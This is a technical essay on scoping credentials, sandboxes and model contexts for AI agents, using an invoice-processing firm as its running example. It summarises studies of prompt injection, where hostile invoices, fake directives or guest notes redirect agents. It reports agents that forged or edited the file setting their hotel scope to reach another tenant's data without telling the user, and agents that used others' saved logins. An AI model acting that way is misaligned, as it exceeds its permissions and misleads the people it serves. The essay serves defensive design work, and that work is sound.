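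One version of the service accepted a broad token that was signed, tied to a single task and had an expiry time, but did not limit actions or resources. With this token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the five small open models' decisions ended in a harmful action. The other three versions also restricted the token to the actions and resources that the task needed, and none of them carried out a harmful action. The models had chosen 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the broad token let 1,649 of them through. The models were just as easy to mislead with the narrower tokens, but the service refused their requests outside the task and no legitimate ones.

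Hagverdiyev wrote the correct permissions for each task by hand, which isn't possible on a platform with thousands of different tasks. Even a perfect list can be too broad at a given moment. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that permissions granted for a whole task are available before the agent first needs them and after it last uses them. If the invoice assistant reads invoices and then schedules payments, it already has permission to pay while it is reading the hostile invoice.

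### Hardy's compiler

The general problem is much older than language models and got its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in its own home directory so that it could keep usage statistics, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

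The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

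Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

One weakness of shared agent platforms listed in *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) is that agents call tools with their own credentials instead of those of the person who made the request. For example, an invoice assistant might work for a trainee but log in with the firm's key. The accounting service accepts the key and returns whatever it permits, including ledgers that the trainee is not allowed to open.

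### When the deputy is a language model

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that a language model is a worse deputy than a compiler. They call a deputy stochastic when it meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and selects which part of that authority to use.
- The same input can lead it to different selections, and nothing proves that a selection matches the requester's rights.
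- Instructions and data reach it through one channel.

An operator can't rely on instructions that tell the model whose authority it is using, since they are just more text in the shared channel. Testing can't certify the model either, because its selections vary.

The weakness appears in a very common design. A tool takes a tenant's ID as one of its inputs, and the server checks that the caller may access that tenant. This is safe for an ordinary program, whose code determines which ID it sends. A model's choice of ID depends on everything it has read. The server's check will still pass for any tenant the caller may access, so the data within reach of one successful injection are:

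`Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all tenants t in E(p)`

Here *p* is the caller, *E(p)* is the set of tenants the caller may access, and *Rows(t)* is tenant *t*'s data. The symbol ⋃ means the sets are combined. If the bookkeeper's login covers five client companies, the formula gives all five companies' records, even when the run concerns only one of them. The firm's own key gives the records of all 40. The sandbox doesn't appear in the formula, so moving from one sandbox per agent to one per run doesn't change the result.

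### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested this on hotel management software operated by the company that employs three of the four researchers. In 373 trials across eight model configurations, an agent worked for one hotel with an account that could access three. In some trials, the user asked for the same figures from a second hotel on the plausible pretext of comparing properties. Others used a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. The researchers judged each trial from the server's log and ignored the agent's account of what it had done.

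The results for the pretext were as follows.

| Version of the tool | Trials | Agent obtained the other hotel's data | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a hotel ID, which the server checks | 41 | 26 | Through the tool |
| Takes no hotel ID | 56 | 12 | By changing the hotel outside the tool |
| Takes a hotel ID, and the agent has instructions never to look up another hotel | 33 | 0 | – |

With the checked ID, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. The other 15 trials all used models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, which never tried. The rate of 26 out of 26 therefore measures how the server handled these requests, while 26 out of 41 also depends on which models the researchers included.

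These were still leaks, even though the account was valid for both hotels and managers do compare properties, because neither the server nor the model could distinguish an authorised comparison from an unauthorised one. The request looked normal, so a filter for hostile text would probably have passed it too.

The written instruction worked well in the researchers' trials. Claude read the other hotel's data in all 18 pretext trials without the instruction and in none of 18 with it. Zero in 33 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 10%. Obedience also varied sharply between models. When the tool took a hotel ID and the instruction was absent, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each followed the fake system directive in 18 of 18 trials. The GPT-5.6 models followed it in none of 15, and Claude in none of 13. An operator who switches models could gain or lose this protection without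 changing anything else.

When the tool took no hotel ID, the agent couldn't use it to request another hotel, and no call that named another hotel succeeded. However, the test software kept the name of the current hotel in a plain file, and many agents could write to that file from a command line. Gemini got round the restriction in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 1 of 13. Five of these twelve agents created a new file that named the other hotel, and seven edited the existing one. None mentioned this in its answer to the user.

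The forgeries were also hard to detect. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar file locations and missed the seven edits. Some agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial, so the log recorded their actions under that trial. An audit log that identifies people by the credential they present will generally record a thief's actions under the owner's name.

A command line made forgery possible, but Claude forged nothing in 15 trials with one or in 15 trials without one. Even so, operators can't control how the next model will behave, but they can control whether an agent has write access to the file that sets its scope.

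### Taking the scope from a signed credential

The remedy that Baig and colleagues propose keeps the choice of tenant away from the agent:

1. The user logs in, and an identity service issues a token that lists the tenants the user may access. The service signs the token with a private key.
2. A gateway discards any other statement of identity in the request and checks the signature.
3. The server reads the permitted tenants from the token. The tools have no input for them.
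4. A layer below the tools adds the matching filter to every database query.

An agent could rewrite the list in a token, but the signature would no longer match. The live hotel system rejected all seven missing, altered or invalid logins that the researchers tried, including a token with a widened list. They did not test whether it accepted a valid login.

The filter has to cover every table a query touches. In the hotel database, up to 15.72% of the rows in one table pointed to another tenant's record, because the hotels shared a register of guests. A query that filtered the bookings but not the register would have revealed names and telephone numbers from other hotels.

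Document search needs a permission filter because it ranks documents by relevance alone. Arceo and Narsing created three artificial tenants with 100 documents each and sent 300 queries aimed at another tenant's material. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned some of that material. With the check, none did, and searches took about 19 milliseconds longer. The check also stopped all 90 of their prompt injections, because the search service withheld the documents regardless of the model's request. But a filter that runs only after the search can discard nearly everything the search found. In a collection of 50,000 passages, filtering after the search returned almost none of the relevant passages the user was allowed to see.

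The slowdown was larger in the hotel system. A database index lets the software go straight to one hotel's rows. When a user may access several hotels, the filter receives a list, and an obvious way to apply it is to pass each row's hotel number to a function that searches the list. The database then has to read the whole index. A query written this way took 5,781 milliseconds. A better version took 101 milliseconds by turning the list into a small temporary table and looking up each of its hotels in the index. This helps only on tables that have the index, and about a fifth had none.

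The live system does not use the faster version because it would require changes to the production database. Instead, it filters data in one application module, so any code that connects to the database without going through that module can read every tenant's data. Activepieces has a similar exposure in its shared database. The module was also slow for users with many hotels. Between 10 and 15 hotels, the database changed its search strategy and the typical query time rose from 1.1 to 10 seconds. Baig and colleagues blame a missing index, but they could not add one to test this because their copy of the database was read-only.

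They also open a new database connection for each request, which takes 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. A reused connection could pass the previous user's list of tenants to the next user, much as a reused sandbox carries over files. This was measured over a private network link, so the delay would probably be shorter on most systems.

These figures come from one database with its own peculiarities, and the check on real permissions involved a single user's account. A more basic limit is that the guarantee only keeps an agent within what its credential permits. In the experiment, the session file named only the current hotel, but a token issued at login may name all of a user's tenants. When a tool has to work with one of them, the proposed design lets the agent choose which. An agent compromised by prompt injection could presumably choose the wrong one. To prevent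 this, the accountancy firm would need a token that names only the client whose invoices the run is processing.

### Environment variables, per-run tokens and proxies

A platform can deliver a secret to a run in several ways, which differ in what an injected agent can take away with it.

| Method | What code in the sandbox holds | What an injected agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable with a permanent key | The real key | Use it, or copy it out and use it until someone revokes it |
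| Short-lived token for one run | A real but temporary token | Use it, or copy it out and use it until it expires |
| Credential proxy | A connection name or a stand-in value | Use the secret through the proxy during the run |

An environment variable is the simplest way to supply a credential, and most software is built to read credentials this way. But every program that inherits the variable can read it, including scripts in a downloaded skill. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls this "ambient authority", because a skill running on the user's own computer gets the privileges of the process that started it without anyone approving each one. Copies of credentials also tend to spread. An audit described in *Caging the Agents* found them in start-up scripts, in settings files that any user of the machine could read, and in project folders.

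Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who placed malicious instructions in material that another AI company's automated evaluation sandbox processed. The attacker obtained the credentials held in the sandbox, including production keys for several AI providers, and used those keys to continue the attack and pursue other targets. From the same infrastructure, the attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The keys were already inside the sandbox, and nothing in the account suggests that the attacker had to escape it. Leaving production keys in a sandbox is an easy mistake to make with evaluation systems, because they exist to process untrusted material and their operators may think of them as mere tests.

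A per-run token limits how long a stolen secret is useful. In *Isolated agent environments (devbox model)*, a guide for engineering teams by the consultancy VirtusLab, the platform creates credentials when a task starts and revokes them when it destroys the environment. VirtusLab also recommends a hard time limit, because environments that nobody destroys accumulate credentials. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) computes permissions from a description of the task, so that a machine has no standing access while it is idle.

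The permission systems of outside services limit how precise such a token can be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a permission to send email that doesn't specify the recipient or content. The firm may want a token that only allows sending one statement to one client, but the mail service may offer only a general permission to send email.

A credential proxy keeps the secret out of the sandbox. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare system in which the proxy is a second container beside each agent's own. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The proxy can also limit the number, size and destinations of requests.

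Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy that their own company, Corvic, sells. Their program, running inside a sandbox, successfully called the code-hosting service GitHub without having a GitHub key. They did not find the key in the environment variables, the usual files or their own outgoing request. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and the replies showed that the proxy had not attached the key for these wrong destinations. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but 16 checks by the vendor can't show much about how the proxy would withstand an attacker who looks for unusual routes, and Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects from a permitted site to another one.

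One connection in the test failed because the proxy put the key in a request header, while the service, a source of economic data, expected it elsewhere in the request. No secret leaked.

### Gumloop's stand-in values

Gumloop now uses a proxy for new secrets, and its documentation explains the details that decide who can use what. Suppose the firm stores its accounting key under the variable name `LEDGER_KEY`:

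1. Whoever saves the key must list at least one site that may receive it, and can list up to ten.
2. Code in the sandbox reads `LEDGER_KEY` and gets a stand-in value.
3. The code sends the stand-in to the accounting service in a header used for logging in.
4. Gumloop checks the destination against the list and, if it matches, replaces the stand-in with the real key.

Only requests to sites on a secret's list carry the real key, so if a hostile invoice causes the agent to send `LEDGER_KEY` to an attacker's website, the attacker receives only a stand-in value. This arrangement doesn't work with services that accept a key only in the body of a request. Code can still get the real value of secrets saved without a list of sites, so a customer with older secrets may have less protection than the current design suggests.

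A person who adds a site to the list of permitted sites has to enter the key again, presumably so that someone who can edit the entry but doesn't know the key can't have it sent elsewhere. The agent can also ask for a secret during a conversation and fill in the permitted sites itself. The user can't edit those sites in the dialog, only decline to create the secret. An agent compromised by prompt injection might therefore propose an attacker's address, and the user would have to notice it and decline.

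Gumloop separates ownership of a secret from its binding, which connects the secret to a variable name on an agent. When several bindings use the same name, an agent-owned binding overrides a personal one, which overrides a team one. Suppose the team has a read-only key, the trainee has a key for two client companies, and the finance director has a key for all 40.

| Bindings for `LEDGER_KEY` | Key that the trainee's run uses |
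|---|---|
| Team | The team's read-only key, if the trainee has access to the team |
| Team and trainee's personal | The trainee's key for two clients |
| Team, trainee's personal and agent-owned (the director's key) | The director's key for all 40 clients |

The agent-owned binding is convenient because the assistant behaves the same way for everyone, and people outside the team can use it without seeing the key. But it creates Hardy's problem. The trainee's instructions are carried out with the authority of the director's key, and the trainee's own narrower key has no effect. The accounting service would presumably record the trainee's actions under the director's name. Gumloop also gives each conversation its own sandbox, but this doesn't help because every sandbox gets a stand-in for the same key. An agent-owned key is safe only if even the agent's least trusted user should be allowed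 to do everything the key permits.

### What a proxy still permits

A proxy stops code from copying a secret, but the code can still use it during the run. Gumloop warns customers to bind only the credentials an agent needs, because the agent's code "can use them to act on your behalf". If malicious instructions in an invoice take over a run with access to the director's key, the run can read all 40 ledgers through the proxy or change a supplier's bank details. These requests go to a permitted destination and look properly authorised. The attacker may not need another way out of the sandbox, because the run could copy one client's figures into a comment on an invoice that an outsider can open in the same accounting service.

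In the theft that Anthropic describes, a proxy would have prevented the attacker from taking the keys and using them elsewhere, but would not by itself have stopped the injected sandbox from making requests with them. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats out of 25 before and after adding their proxy. The rating for a key pasted into a prompt dropped from 25 to 4, while the rating for a connection with too many privileges dropped only from 20 to 15. The scores are the vendor's own judgement, but the pattern makes sense, because a proxy limits where the secret is exposed without reducing the permissions it grants.

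To narrow the permission as well, the proxy has to examine what each request would do. Gumloop does this for code repositories. An agent can copy a repository that the user may read, but Gumloop blocks the command that uploads changes, so the agent has to make them through separate tools with their own approvals. For the accounting service, the firm could have the proxy accept only requests that read the current client's invoices. The proxy would need to get the client's identity from the scheduler that started the run, since an agent compromised by prompt injection could give a false one. If the proxy serves several runs, it also has to know which run sent each request. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a proxy of this kind, designed for agents that the operator doesn't trust, which ties each permission to a session.

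### Recording whose login it is

A proxy can't help with a password that is already in the agent's memory. In their stress test, where the only login for an app belonged to another user, So and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the notes matters by changing only the text around that login.

Naming the owner in the sentence that recorded the login made the largest difference. One version of a note said that an earlier session had logged into Gmail with a username and password, and the other added that the session was for Norman. Across 305 pairs of runs, the agents used the wrong account 92 times without the name and once with it. They were not simply matching the name to the username, because the effect held when the usernames were phone numbers. In that case, each of two models misused the login in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it.

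Other warnings were less reliable. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the wrong account when the memory listed logins as plain records.

| What the memory or instructions contained | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's login, with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| The same, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 |
| The same as the first row, with a rule to use only the requester's logins | 13 | 25 |
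| The same as the first row, with the user's own login also present | 1 | 0 |

The last row suggests that agents mostly used the wrong login when they had no better one. If so, a platform that reliably supplies each user's own credential would prevent much of the misuse, at least when no attacker is involved.

An ordinary test of whether the task succeeded could miss the problem. In 29 runs by three of the models, the agent used another person's account and still passed the environment's official check. In one of these runs, it bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card and passed all nine tests.

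Naming owners also reduced task completion when the memory held only the user's own logins. Agents given the narrative notes with names completed three to five fewer tasks per model than they did with other wordings or no memory. The figures come from one simulated environment, and most of the notes came from templates, so a real assistant's notes might work differently.

The owner names also have to be correct. When So and colleagues falsely listed the requester as the owner of another person's login, the two models used that login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs with narrative notes, and in 32 and 30 when the owner's name came first in a record. A platform should therefore take the name from the verified login of the session that produced the note, not from anything the agent has read. As So and colleagues conclude, "owner text is not access control". They tried 54 ways of storing and retrieving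 the logins. Between 28.9% and 99.6% of the apps that tasks required came with another user's credential, and only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

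## Separating the items of one run

Even if every run has its own sandbox and a short-lived token, the items inside a run can still mix. The accountancy firm's nightly run processes 1,000 invoices from many suppliers to 40 client companies in the same sandbox.

If the agent handles the invoices one at a time, a hostile sixteenth invoice can change how the agent handles the remaining 984. It can't affect how the agent read the first fifteen, but it might still cause the agent to reveal their contents or overwrite their results.

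### Three routes from one invoice to the next

Suppose the sixteenth invoice contains an injected instruction and the agent follows it. The effect can reach later invoices in three ways.

The first is a file in the agent's working folder where it keeps a list of suppliers' bank details to avoid looking them up each time. The instruction causes the agent to write the attacker's account number beside another supplier's name. When the agent reaches that supplier's invoice, number 300, it reads the list and prepares a payment to the attacker.

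The second is a changed setting or package. The agent installs an altered version of the library that extracts text from PDFs. The altered library replaces account numbers but otherwise works normally, so from invoice 17 onwards the model receives text with false account numbers.

The third is text in the model's context, its running list of messages. The invoice contains a sentence saying that the firm has waived order numbers for the rest of the batch. Nothing on the disk changes, but the sentence stays in the context, and the model may apply it to every later invoice.

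| Route | New sandbox for each invoice | New model context for each invoice |
|---|---|---|
| False bank details in a file | Closes it | Leaves it open |
| Altered PDF library | Closes it | Leaves it open |
| False rule in the model's context | Leaves it open | Closes it |

The examples are hypothetical, and the table is reasoning from how sandboxes and message lists work. It assumes that the sandboxes share no storage.

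### One conversation across many sandboxes

Deleting the sandbox after each invoice does not fully isolate the invoices if the whole batch shares one model conversation. The seventeenth invoice gets a clean sandbox, but the control program still sends the model a conversation history that contains the sixteenth invoice, and the model uses that history to write commands for the new sandbox. Hostile text in the sixteenth invoice can therefore influence those commands without being copied between sandboxes.

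A May 2026 comparison of agents with operating systems by Pirch and colleagues helps to explain the gap. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so programs that a script runs in turn can exchange data only through explicit channels, such as temporary files. Pirch and colleagues found no such deliberate isolation between tool calls in the four agents they studied. Some isolation occurred by accident, when an agent summarised a long conversation and dropped part of it. They propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, but did not build or test this. All four agents are assistants that people install themselves, so hosted platforms for batch work may differ.

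Experiments show that a hostile instruction in one item can change the answers to other items in the same context. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, studied batch prompting, which saves money by putting several questions into one request to a model. They built 8,000 batches of five questions. One question in each batch contained a hostile instruction, such as to put a web link in every answer or to alter every result. On average, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of answers from GPT-4o and 69.8% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Batches of ten were about as vulnerable as batches of five.

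Telling the model to treat each question independently reduced the rate to 0.7% for Claude but only to 46.2% for GPT-4o. How well a written instruction worked again depended heavily on the model, though these models are old and newer ones may well do better.

An agent usually reads its items one after another, not in a single request. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the hostile text arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. This fits the idea that hostile text has another chance to affect the agent at every later step. But the tasks in each group were probably different, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

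A shared context also threatens confidentiality. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes apps that share one conversation, where text from a malicious app could instruct the model to include the user's latest hotel booking in a summary and email it to an attacker. The app never had access to the booking. Similarly, the sixteenth invoice could cause the model to copy another client's figures into a reply to a supplier, even though the sandbox that held them no longer exists.

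One alternative is to keep the conversation but take away the agent's tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference version whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference version lacks. Computer-checked proofs in the paper show that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool an injection could misuse. The proofs assume that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

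In a batch, such an agent would lose its payment tool at the first invoice and have to process the other 999 without it. Returning the tool for the second invoice would break the condition. A new agent with an empty context has read nothing untrusted, so it can start with its tools, but it would also have to give them up when it opened its invoice.

Long batches may also reduce accuracy when there is no attack, but the evidence is weak. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 18 of 30 planted errors in ten documents and 4 of 144 in another 48. The paper attributes the drop to batch size, but the first set was split into batches of seven and three and the second into batches of eight, so batch size alone is very unlikely to explain it.

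### The robotics experiment

In *When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026), Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi compared shared and separate model calls. Two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. Normally, one request to the model contained both robots' observations, and the model returned an action for each. The researchers added a notice to Alice's observations saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that someone should break them immediately. They counted the runs in which Bob acted on the notice.

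| Model calls | Who received the notice | Runs in which Bob acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, first test | Alice | 5 of 5 |
| Shared, repeated | Alice | 3 of 5 |
| Separate | Alice | 0 of 5 |
| Separate | Both | 5 of 5 |

By the formula for clean trials, seeing no spread in only five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. Five more runs with three robots and separate calls also showed no spread, and the result is what one would expect if the shared request carries the notice. But the experiment used one old model, GPT-4o-mini, in one simulated kitchen, so it doesn't show how much separation would help elsewhere.

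The spread went in only one direction. When only Bob received the notice, Alice never acted on it. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to her earlier place in the prompt and recommend putting agents that read untrusted material last. Their explanation is doubtful, because the model receives both robots' observations before it writes either action. The model may instead tend to give extra jobs to the later robot, which would fit with Bob doing most of the breaking when both robots had the notice in a shared call. The one-way effect is more certain when invoices arrive in sequence, because the model can't act on an invoice it hasn't received.

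Separate calls also left some things shared, including a planner and a common memory. The researchers tried 12 new versions of the notice, and the first 11 failed to make Bob break anything. The last one claimed that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was carrying. That claim entered the common memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four. Bob broke the egg in one run. Giving each invoice a new context could fail in the same way if every context includes the same notes file.

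### Splitting, isolating and recombining

To close all three routes, the firm has to separate the sandbox, the context and the credential together, and control what comes back:

1. Ordinary code splits the batch into single invoices before any model reads them. It labels each with a client, using a trusted source such as the mailbox that received it.
2. The platform starts a sandbox from a clean image for each invoice and copies in only that invoice.
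3. The control program starts a new model context with fixed instructions and that invoice.
4. The agent gets a credential that can read only that client's records, or none if it only has to extract figures.
5. The agent returns a fixed set of fields, such as an amount, a date and a supplier chosen from the firm's register. Ordinary code rejects anything else.
6. The platform deletes the sandbox and the context.
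7. Ordinary code combines the results. If an agent with the power to make payments has to take part, it receives only the checked fields and no free text.

Researchers have tested versions of steps 3, 5 and 7, and the other steps are based on reasoning. The case for a separate sandbox and credential for each item is inferred from the effects of shared files and keys between runs, since the same mechanisms operate between items. Few sources discuss sandboxes for single items, and the tests below separate model contexts, not sandboxes.

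### The map-reduce pattern and later tests

The core of this procedure is the map-reduce pattern. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues adapted it from a proposal by Willison. The name comes from a method for spreading a large computation over many machines, in which a "map" step processes each piece of data separately and a "reduce" step combines the results.

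In their own example, an agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, a hostile file can make it search for other documents and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no. At worst, a hostile file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a real one. This protection only works if the model that writes the email attaches the files without reading them.

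Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give two safe designs for the reduce step. One uses a calculation instead of a language model, chosen so that a few false inputs can't greatly distort its output. The other uses an agent with tools, but only after software checks that each result has a harmless form, such as a number.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the second design strictly. The agent that reads untrusted material can return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. The paper also limits the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. In a shopping agent, for example, each customer review becomes two scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. No attack succeeded in the paper's three case studies, on shopping,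 scheduling meetings and fixing software.

Some results have to include text, such as an invoice number to quote on a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the dual LLM pattern, in which the agent with tools handles only a label, such as `$VAR$`, and ordinary software replaces the label with the real text when it makes the payment. The agent never sees the text, so it can't follow any instructions in it, although the recipient of the payment message might.

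Wen and colleagues allowed text fields and measured how much they weakened security. In their system, a main agent states which fields it expects before it calls a tool, and a temporary worker reads the tool's output and fills in those fields. The results with GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
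| Separate contexts only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Separate contexts, with a checker and a cleaning step | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| Checker and cleaning step, with one shared context | 8.62% | 62.49% |

Separating the contexts provided most of the protection, but by itself it reduced the number of tasks completed. The cleaning step, which removes suspected instructions and lets the worker try again, recovered the lost tasks.

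Text fields are the main remaining weakness. A field for a supplier's name, for example, can contain an instruction after the real name. The main agent also accepts any JSON result without strictly enforcing the list of expected fields. When the researchers wrote an attack that told the worker to add an extra field, the success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43%. Automatically refined attacks reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% on the banking tasks, so a firm that makes payments should enforce the list exactly.

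*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) instead lets a program specify which conversations to isolate from each other, with a mathematical guarantee about what information can flow between them. An agent built this way resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

These results come from tasks that divide fairly well into separate parts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight defences and found none that combined strong protection, high usefulness and speed. It warns that isolation can severely reduce an agent's usefulness in complex tasks.

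A result can fit a strict format and still be false. Jacob and colleagues say their claims don't cover misleading values. A compromised agent could report €9,000 for a €900 invoice, and the number would pass the format check. To catch the error, the firm would have to compare the amount with the original order. The pattern limits the false figure to one invoice, but the firm still loses money if it pays.

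### Finding duplicate invoices

An agent that sees only one invoice can't notice that the supplier sent it twice, so the firm has to compare invoices somewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues face a similar problem in ranking job applicants. If one model reads all the CVs, an applicant can include an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In their design, a separate model turns each CV into fixed fields, such as years of experience, and the reduce step ranks applicants by those fields. A dishonest applicant can still exaggerate but can't interfere with how the models read the other CVs.

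The same approach should work for finding duplicate invoices, though this is an untested inference. Each agent returns an invoice's supplier, date, amount and number. Ordinary code then removes spaces and punctuation from the number, hashes it, and looks for invoices with matching fields, so no later agent has to read the number itself.

Scanning errors and retyped invoices will produce near matches that need judgement. For those, the firm can show a model just the two invoices in a new context, give it no tools, and accept only yes or no as an answer. A hostile invoice could then affect only comparisons that include it. Comparing every pair in the batch this way would take 499,500 requests, while comparing only pairs within each client would take 12,000. Using code to select likely pairs first would reduce that much further.

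An attacker could still submit an invoice that copies a competitor's details, causing the firm to reject the genuine invoice as the duplicate, so a person should decide which of the two to pay. A duplicate may also arrive months later, so the firm needs a register of past invoices that outlasts every sandbox. If only the combining code can write to it, an agent can't plant arbitrary text there, although false values could still enter through the checked fields.

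### Retrying one item

If an agent fails on invoice 16, because of a timeout for example, and the platform retries it in the same sandbox, the second attempt inherits whatever the first left behind. This can easily happen by accident with per-item scope, because the key consists of the run and the item, which are the same for both attempts. The platform should delete the first sandbox before retrying or add the attempt number to the key.

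A retry should also start from a disk snapshot taken before the agent opened the invoice, because a copy of the failed sandbox keeps any hostile file. Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers both snapshots, which it calls checkpoints, and forks, which copy the files of a running sandbox but not its processes. The model's context needs to be reset too, because developers often add the previous error message to help the model avoid the same mistake, and that message may contain text from the invoice. Wen and colleagues' workers avoid this when reporting a failure to the main agent by using one of a fixed set of error types.

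A retry should start in a clean sandbox, but outside services need a way to tell that it is a retry. If the first attempt made a payment and then crashed, the second may pay again. Many payment services let the caller attach an identifier to a request and ignore repeats with the same identifier. The identifier should include the run and item IDs but not the attempt number, so that the service treats both attempts as the same payment.

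The platform also needs to limit retries, because each attempt is another chance for an attack hidden in an invoice to succeed. Wen and colleagues set a limit for each tool result. When the worker reaches it, the worker returns an error and the main agent continues. The firm could send invoices that reach the limit to a bookkeeper.

### When an item starts more agents

An agent processing an invoice with 300 pages of delivery notes might start several helpers. The helpers can share the invoice's sandbox without exposing other invoices, but they shouldn't get more access than the agent that started them. They can easily get too much if a general service starts them and gives them the credentials for the whole run.

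Railway's example application prepares a code repository once, saves a checkpoint, and starts four agents in separate sandboxes to review the code from different angles. It destroys each sandbox afterwards, even if the review fails. But every sandbox receives the same three keys for AI services, and each agent returns its review as text. This is reasonable for four reviews of one repository. If the sandboxes held different clients' invoices, a compromised agent could copy the shared keys, and its text could influence any agent that read all four results.

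A fresh context doesn't protect a helper from the agent that gives it instructions. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), a central agent calls specialist helpers, and each starts with only the message the central agent wrote. When the overall objective was harmful, central agents divided it into narrow instructions without passing it on. A helper that receives only "find the account number on page 12" has little chance of recognising that it is helping with a theft.

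A check outside the helpers can draw on more information. In Wen and colleagues' system, helpers can start further helpers, but a separate model must approve any helper's call that could change something, such as sending a message. This model receives the user's request and the list of calls, but not the documents that the helpers read. Some hostile text could still reach it, because a compromised helper writes the details of its own calls. When the invoice is finished, the platform should also stop every helper started for it, including those started by other helpers. Otherwise, one may keep running with a credential that should have expired.

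### Grouping by client

The firm can also use one sandbox, model context and credential for each client's invoices, a scope between the whole run and the single invoice. A hostile invoice then exposes at most 24 others. The agent can compare invoices within the group directly, which makes duplicates easier to find. Pirch and colleagues similarly suggest that agents with several users should have a separate session store and workspace for each user.

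*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a question-answering system that uses groups to limit damage. The system divides retrieved passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers, so a few corrupted passages can affect only a few groups. Similarly, three hostile invoices can compromise at most three of the firm's 40 groups.

Those groups all produce answers to the same question, so sound answers can outvote a corrupted one. The analogy is limited because the firm's groups produce different results, so the other 39 can't be used to correct a false payment in the fortieth.

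Grouping by client protects clients from each other, but one supplier's invoice could still change the bank details that the agent uses for another supplier to the same client. The firm could combine the two scopes by using a separate agent to read each invoice and return checked fields. One agent per client would then match those fields to orders and prepare payments. Each client's agent would see everything it needs about that client without reading any supplier's free text. Whether the extra sandboxes are worth paying for depends partly on how many invoices come from suppliers the firm doesn't know.

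## What narrower scoping costs

If the accountancy firm gives every invoice its own sandbox, the platform has to start, prepare and delete 1,000 sandboxes a night instead of one. This adds several kinds of overhead, which grow in different ways.

| Cost | What it consists of | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | Creating the container or microVM | More sandboxes |
| Preparation | Installing packages, cloning code, loading files | More sandboxes, and larger projects |
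| Memory and idle capacity | What each sandbox holds while it waits | More sandboxes open at once |
| Lost caches and working state | Repeating downloads and rewriting scripts | More items that could have reused each other's work |
| Cleanup | Stopping sandboxes and deleting their files | More sandboxes that nothing stops |
| Debugging and recovery | Working out what happened in a sandbox that no longer exists | More failures |

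Narrower permissions have drawbacks, including slower queries. One hotel database query ran 57 times slower with the obvious filter than with a better one.

### The cost formula

For a batch of work, the first two costs combine with the work itself as follows:

`total sandbox time = (number of sandboxes × start and preparation time) + (number of items × work time)`

Suppose starting and preparing a sandbox takes 10 seconds. The table gives the totals for 1,000 invoices when each takes 6 seconds of work and when each takes 10 minutes.

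| Scope | Sandboxes | Total with 6 seconds of work | Total with 10 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
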